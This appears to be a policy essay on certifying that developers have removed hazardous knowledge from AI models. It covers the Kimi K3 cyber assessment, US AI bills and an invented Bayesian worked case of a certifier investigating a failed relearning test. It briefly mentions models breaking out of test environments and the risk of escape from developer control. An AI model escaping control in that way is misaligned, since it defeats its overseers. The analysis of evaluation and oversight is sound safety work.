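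The further effects of a suspension depend on who requires the certificate. If no law or contract requires one for release, the developer could publish its next model the following day without it, and the suspension would be only a warning. If a regulator did require a certificate before release, the certifier's decision would keep new weights off the market without a recall order, and the developer would have much more reason to fight it. Appeals should therefore be quick, but the suspension should stay in force while people who took no part in the original decision hear the appeal.

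### Kimi K3: a warning four days before the weights were due

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights anyway.

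Kimi K3 held no removal certificate. The evaluators tested its hacking ability and safeguards, not whether Moonshot had removed hazardous knowledge, so their finding was not a failed certification check. The case still shows what the authorities could do with a warning that arrived just before a release.

The warning was mixed. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The evaluators had given it initial access to the network, which had no active defenders and contained a planted attack route. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while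 the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

These results don't make an overwhelming case for stopping the release, since models better at hacking were already available. But the evaluators tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, users could remove whatever safeguards it had. Its capability therefore matters more than how well it refused requests in July.

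UK AISI and CAISI published their findings without ordering or recommending a delay. The Commission couldn't use Article 93 until its enforcement powers began on 2 August. By then, the weights had been public for six days if Moonshot kept to its schedule. The Commission could have acted after that, but only for the European market and against a Chinese company. A fine is a weaker threat to a firm with few sales or assets in the Union.

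Moonshot has kept more control over Kimi K3 than Microsoft had over WizardLM 2. According to TechInformed, its custom licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, but certain businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Many users will depend on such businesses, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, about 20 times as much as the largest WizardLM 2 model. A regulator could press Moonshot to end those agreements. But organisations that run the model only for themselves don't need one, and these could include a well-funded group that wants to misuse it.

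If Kimi K3 had held a certificate and failed a removal check on 23 July, its certifier could have suspended the certificate that day. Hosts would then have had four days to decide whether to accept the model's files. Moonshot could still have published the files on its own site, unless a law made the certificate a condition of release.

### US proposals in December 2026

No US law yet does this, but the bills before Congress come closer than the AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

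| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The model meets government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

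The MONITOR Act would make it easiest to give a removal certificate legal force, because the regulator could refuse to approve a model without one. Under the SAFE AI Act, a failed check would lead to a decision faster, because government evaluators would do the testing themselves and report to the department that could block the release. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but consider its timetable the biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

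For open-weight developers, the crucial provision in the SAFE AI Act draft requires testing before a company deploys a model, internally or externally. Publishing weights is external deployment in the ordinary sense, so a developer covered by the Act would presumably have to pass the tests before uploading them. A bill from the previous year is more explicit. Its definition of "deploy", reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), includes releasing an open-source system.

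The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could be a heavy burden for an open-weight developer, which can't update or switch off the copies that cause harm. But the rule may not cover the main danger of hazardous knowledge. If someone deliberately uses a model to plan a biological attack, a court might find that the rule doesn't apply because the harm comes from the user's intended action.

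Other proposals differ mostly in how easily the government could stop a model. A House bill in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

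Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own draft in October. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. A removal check would be hard to use with such a threshold because it measures what a model knows, not how many people an attack would hurt.

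Supporters of binding rules mainly argue that companies shouldn't judge their own products. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote in a letter to the Senate (2026) that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. The same limit applies to voluntary certificates, because a developer can stop seeking them after its first failure.

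### Objections to controls on weights

Many defenders of open models think restrictions would do more harm than the models. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, described an open letter against limits on open weights that the chip maker Nvidia organised in July. Most of the AI industry supported it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it appeared, but Anthropic had not signed by the end of the month. Masnick argues that holding back open models would damage the wider industry that builds on them. Nvidia sells chips to that industry, so it has a financial interest in opposing limits, but small companies and researchers do depend on models they can run and alter themselves.

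Competition with China makes the objection stronger. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for open models. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models. If a US law kept a certified American model off the market after a failed check, users might switch to a Chinese model that nobody had checked.

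Blocking a model achieves little if people can already download an equally knowledgeable one, so this argument is strongest when the blocked model would be the first of its kind. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. That suggests a block might sometimes delay access by only months, but the estimate doesn't cover biology. Certification could also be a condition of a safe harbour. If the law protected developers from some liability only while their pipeline was certified, a suspension would give them a reason to hold back new weights even without a ban.

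Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A model regulator could meet similar requirements by publishing its pass mark in advance and going to court within days of blocking a release. A private certifier normally wouldn't have to, because the First Amendment restrains the government, but that could change if the law made its certificate a condition of publishing.

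Export controls are faster, but they have the same weakness as a recall. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, so the controls can work only at the right chokepoints. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it went much further than the order required and disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order worked immediately because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. A similar order to an American open-weight developer would have to arrive before the upload, and it wouldn't affect a model like Kimi K3, which a Chinese company developed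 and published.

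## A worked investigation: one of six certified models fails

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer has made six language models, A to F, with one removal pipeline that relies on data filtering. A to D run on the developer's own servers, and E and F are open-weight. A certifier audited the filters, the data logs and the staff's procedures, then certified the pipeline and all six models without testing any of them. The developer plans to publish the weights of a seventh model, G, in ten days and wants to add it to the certificate.

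The certifier now runs its first outcome check, a relearning test on model A. It trains a copy of A on 300 million tokens of biology papers and asks the copy 600 unpublished questions. A score above 32% fails, and the copy scores 46%.

The certifier should have looked at some finished models earlier. Under EU law on medium-risk medical devices, a certifier must assess the technical documentation of at least one representative device from each group before certifying a manufacturer's quality system, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb and IVDR* (2019). This is a document review rather than a laboratory test, but it makes the certifier examine particular products.

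### The first day

The certifier promptly stores A's weights, the further-trained copy, the questions, the outputs and the settings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a procedure for inspecting a power plant after a safety problem, lists prompt data collection and preservation of evidence as part of a sound investigation by the plant.

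The developer's evidence is easier to lose than the certifier's. An engineer who quickly patches the filter in good faith may destroy the only record of what it used to let through, so the certifier takes its own copy of the filter, the thresholds, the logs and any intermediate versions of the six models.

On the same day, it stops issuing certificates for models from this pipeline, so G has to wait. The developer takes A offline.

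### How much one failure changes

We call the pipeline flawed if a shared stage, such as the filter, lets hazardous knowledge into the models. A model from a sound pipeline can still fail because of a faulty test or a mistake in that model alone. We assume that the certifier put the chance of a flawed pipeline at 5% before the check, and that a model fails the check 80% of the time if the pipeline is flawed and 3% of the time if it is sound.

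Among 10,000 developers in this position, 500 would have flawed pipelines, and 400 of those would see their model fail. Of the 9,500 with sound pipelines, 285 would also see a failure. Flawed pipelines would therefore account for 400 of the 685 failures, so one failure has raised the chance of a flaw from 5% to 58%.

To add the result from a sibling model, it's easier to work with odds, the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of no flaw:

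new odds = old odds × P(result | flawed) ÷ P(result | sound)

Here P(result | flawed) and P(result | sound) are the probabilities of that result if the pipeline is flawed and if it is sound. After A's failure, the odds of a flaw are 400 to 285, or about 1.4. If a sibling also fails, the certifier multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.03, which gives odds of 37 and a 97% chance of a flaw. If the sibling passes, the certifier multiplies them by 0.20/0.97, and the chance falls to 22%. If a second sibling also passes, it falls to about 6%, close to the certifier's starting estimate.

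The starting figure of 5% is the hardest to defend, because no certifier has a track record with such pipelines. A's failure would raise the chance of a flaw to 21% if the starting figure were 1%, and to 87% if it were 20%. For a pipeline that relied on unlearning, 5% would be far too low, since most unlearning methods have failed relearning tests. The certifier can at least measure the two failure rates by running the check on models known to be clean and on small models trained with deliberately broken filters.

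### Examining the test and rerunning it

The certifier first tests the saved copy of A on 200 new questions. It scores 45%, so lucky guesses and leaked questions are unlikely explanations. A clean comparison model scores 27% after the same further training, so the training text didn't teach the answers. A model known to contain the knowledge also fails the check, as expected.

Before anyone reruns the relearning test, the certifier files a plan for a second team to do three more runs on A with new random seeds and report all three. Under the plan, passing runs can't cancel the failure, because the certificate guaranteed that nobody could recover the knowledge within the training budget. The three runs score 43%, 29% and 41%.

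Model A has now failed three runs out of four. This helps the certifier judge how reliable the check is, though it doesn't make A's failure any more final. If A had failed only one run in four, the check would probably miss the same knowledge in most of the other five models, if they had it.

### Reviewing the pipeline and choosing siblings

The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) distinguishes the "extent of condition", which is how far the same fault exists elsewhere, from the "extent of cause", which is how far the root cause may have produced other faults. The certifier examines the extent of condition by testing models B to F for the knowledge found in A. The extent of cause could be wider. If staff changed a threshold in the biology filter without testing the change, they might have done the same to the chemistry filter, even though no model has failed a chemistry test.

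One of the NRC's examples follows the same pattern. After a plant's staff found the root causes of a misaligned safety injection system, its fire protection team realised that the same causes could affect the fire suppression systems, which relied on the same tagging and alignment method. The plant then changed the fire procedure and trained the fire staff.

The NRC also warns against calling something a cause when it only renames the effect, as "the filter missed some documents" does. A root cause would explain why the filter missed them, and correcting it would stop the problem from recurring. The developer should also have to explain why its internal tests passed A.

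The certifier tests siblings B and E first, both at once. According to the training records, B was trained on the same datasets as A, so it is the most likely to share the fault. E is more urgent because people download it every day. If B fails and E passes, the chance that the pipeline is flawed is still 89%, so E's pass does little to offset B's failure.

### Why passes on a weak check can't clear a pipeline

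Suppose the certifier had used a weaker check that fails only 30% of models from flawed pipelines and still fails 3% of models from sound ones. The table gives the chance that the pipeline is flawed under each check.

| Results so far | Check catches 80% | Check catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 5% | 5% |
| A fails | 58% | 34% |
| A and one sibling fail | 97% | 84% |
| A fails, one sibling passes | 22% | 28% |
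| A fails, two siblings pass | 6% | 22% |
| A fails, all five siblings pass | under 0.1% | 9% |

A failure on the weak check is still serious, because models from sound pipelines rarely fail it. But a pass is only weak evidence that the pipeline is sound, because a flawed pipeline's model passes 70% of the time, compared with 97% for a sound one's. Even if all five siblings passed, the chance of a flaw would still be almost twice what it was before anyone tested A. It would take eight passes to bring it below 5%, and the developer has only five siblings to test.

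The calculation assumes that the weak check misses models at random. But the check might detect some kinds of hazardous knowledge every time and others never, for example because all its questions are in English. If so, A's failure shows that the check can detect this particular knowledge, and a pass by a sibling trained on the same data is much stronger evidence that the sibling lacks it. Running the check on A repeatedly helps to distinguish these possibilities. If A fails nearly every time, the check is good at detecting this knowledge, however poor its average record. If A fails only three runs in ten, the certifier needs a better check before it tests any siblings.

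### When the results aren't independent

The calculation also assumes that the siblings' results are independent once we know whether the pipeline is flawed, but a fault in the test could make them fail together. Suppose two of the three percentage points in the sound pipeline's failure rate come from a test fault that would fail every model, such as training text that contains the answers. If A and B both fail, the chance of a flawed pipeline is then 63%, not 97%, because one bad test could explain both results. The clean comparison model is the best protection, since a faulty test would fail it too.

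Differences between siblings cause the opposite error. A flaw might show up only in the largest model, or only in models trained on one late dataset, so a small model's pass may be good evidence about that model without being much evidence about the others. If half of all flaws would affect A but none of the siblings the certifier tests, the chance of a flaw after two sibling passes is 42%, not 6%. The certifier should therefore count a pass as evidence for the pipeline only if the sibling shares the stages under suspicion and is similar in size to A.

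### How other inspectors widen a sample

The EU's rules for vehicle emissions are among the most exact published rules for testing more products after a failure. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), a draft of rules for cars already on the road, has inspectors start with three cars from a family of similar vehicles. They then use a chart of passes and failures to determine whether the result is pass, fail or undecided. While it is undecided, they test more cars, up to ten. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011) uses a similar method for heavy-duty engines, starting with three and adding one at a time.

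The car chart would be far too lenient for hazardous knowledge. For newer vehicle types, a whole family passes if one failure is followed by three passes, so the invented pipeline would be cleared as soon as B, C and D passed. A family can also pass when five cars in a sample of ten slightly exceed the limit. This may be tolerable for exhaust fumes, where the harm depends on the total from many cars, but a single model can give an attacker everything the pipeline was supposed to remove.

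Other parts of the draft would suit a certifier better. One car that emits at least 2.5 times the limit fails the whole sample, whatever the others emit. A certifier could likewise suspend a pipeline after a single failure if the failed model did as well as an unfiltered one. The draft also requires testers to report every test, including invalid ones, and lets each party add results to only one open sample for a given test and vehicle family. A tester therefore can't abandon a sample that is going badly and start another.

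A failed sample leads to an investigation rather than an automatic recall. The investigation must begin within 10 working days and take no more than 60. If the authority finds a breach, the remedy covers all vehicles in the family that are likely to have the same defect. *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (Lindell, 2026) describes testing in Sweden, where the transport agency tested 79 vehicles and two failed. One was a Kia model with an extreme result for nitrogen oxides. When the report came out in March, the agency was still investigating with the manufacturer and had ordered no remedy.

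Factory inspection standards are a worse fit. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) requires stricter sampling when quality gets worse. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspectors switch when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches are rejected, and they stop inspection if five more are rejected under the stricter sampling. One failed model would not trigger the switch. The standard is also meant for a continuing series of batches from one process, and six models are hardly such a series. A companion standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers single batches and short series, where these switching rules don't apply.

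Certifiers of organisations with many sites have the strictest rule. The International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023) lets a certifier visit only a sample of the sites at the first audit. The sample must be at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, which is three for six sites. If one site has a fault, the organisation must find out whether others have it too, and the certifier must take larger or more frequent samples until it is satisfied that the organisation has regained control. A major fault at one site blocks certification for all of them until the organisation corrects it, and the organisation can't avoid this by dropping that site from its application.

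By analogy, a developer shouldn't be able to keep its certificate by removing A from the list until someone has shown that the fault is confined to A.

### Matching the response to the finding

The certifier's decision depends on what the investigation establishes. In the table, "published weights" means those of E and F.

| Finding | Failed model | Siblings | Pipeline certificate | Published weights |
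|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fault proved | Restore it if it passes a corrected test | Recheck any that passed the faulty test | Keep it and resume new certificates | Leave them up |
| Slip in one model | Withdraw its certification; retrain it | Keep those that the records clear | Keep it if the developer improves its internal tests | Leave them up unless the same slip affected them |
| Shared cause | Withdraw its certification; keep it offline | Take affected hosted models offline | Suspend it until new models pass | Ask hosts to remove affected models and warn users |
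| Cause unknown | Withdraw its certification; keep it offline | Keep hosted models up with monitoring; test them all | Suspend it, with written conditions for lifting the suspension | Ask hosts to pause downloads during the tests |

If a mistake affected only A, the certifier should still test at least one sibling, because the developer wrote the records that clear the others. If the siblings share the cause, the certifier shouldn't wait for proof that each one contains the knowledge, because people are still downloading E and F.

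### When nobody finds the cause

Suppose B and E both pass, the records contain no sign of a mistake, and the engineers find nothing wrong with the filter, but A still fails and nobody knows why.

There is a good case against suspending every model. On the first calculation, the pipeline is 94% likely to be sound, and some of the other five models may be useful in hospitals and laboratories. False alarms would also be common. If 3% of models from sound pipelines fail the check, a developer with six such models has a 17% chance of at least one failure, and a developer with 20 has a 46% chance. A rule that suspends every model after any unexplained failure would therefore penalize many careful developers, especially those with the most models.

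Such a rule would also give developers a reason to test less, as a former FDA official feared the Barr ruling would do to drug firms. A certifier paid by the developer has a similar incentive. Compulsory tests would help. After the first audit, the International Accreditation Forum requires a smaller sample of sites to be audited every year, which for six models would mean testing two. But a developer could still leave the scheme unless a law or its customers required the certificate.

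The first reason to suspend everything is that the developer may release more models during the investigation. An investigation limited to 60 working days could last 12 weeks. If the developer publishes an open-weight model every six weeks, waiting for the result would allow two more releases, and those weights couldn't be recalled.

Failing to find a cause for A's failure can also make a flawed pipeline more likely. The earlier assumption was that two of the three percentage points in a sound pipeline's failure rate come from test faults and one from slips. Once the certifier has ruled out a test fault, only a slip could explain A's failure if the pipeline is sound. The chance that the pipeline is flawed is then 81% rather than 58% before any sibling results, and about 15% rather than 6% after two siblings pass. A thorough search that finds no slip would raise the chance again. A search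 that finds no flaw in the pipeline would lower it, but perhaps not by much, because a filter can work as designed and still miss a subject that none of its designers thought of.

On balance, the default should be to suspend releases that nobody can reverse and keep the hosted models running. The developer publishes no new weights from the pipeline, and the certifier asks hosts to pause downloads of E and F. The hosted siblings stay online while the certifier tests them. This treats the open-weight models more harshly on the same evidence, which their developers will resent, but nobody can switch off downloaded copies if those models fail the next test.

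The certifier should also state at the start how the suspension can end, so that one unexplained result doesn't hold up a sound pipeline indefinitely. If a mistaken release is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the threshold for suspension is again about 5%. Three sibling passes on the strong check lower the chance of a flaw from 81% to 3.4%, which is below the threshold. If G then passes its own test before publication, the chance falls to 0.7%, low enough even if a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The three siblings have to include B or another model that shares A's training stages, and the certifier can't count E and G as evidence if their data came from somewhere else.

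With the weak check, the chance of a flaw would stay above 20% even if all five sibling models passed, so the certifier would have to improve the check before lifting the suspension. If the certifier couldn't improve it, the developer might keep its hosted models in service without a certificate, but it would have no good grounds for asking anyone to trust its next open-weight release.

The same threshold also counts against the certifier's decision to certify E and F on a process audit alone. The certifier put the chance of a flaw at 5%, above the exact cut-off of 4.8%. The margin is tiny and the numbers are invented, but one pass on the strong check would have lowered that chance to about 1% before anyone downloaded the weights.
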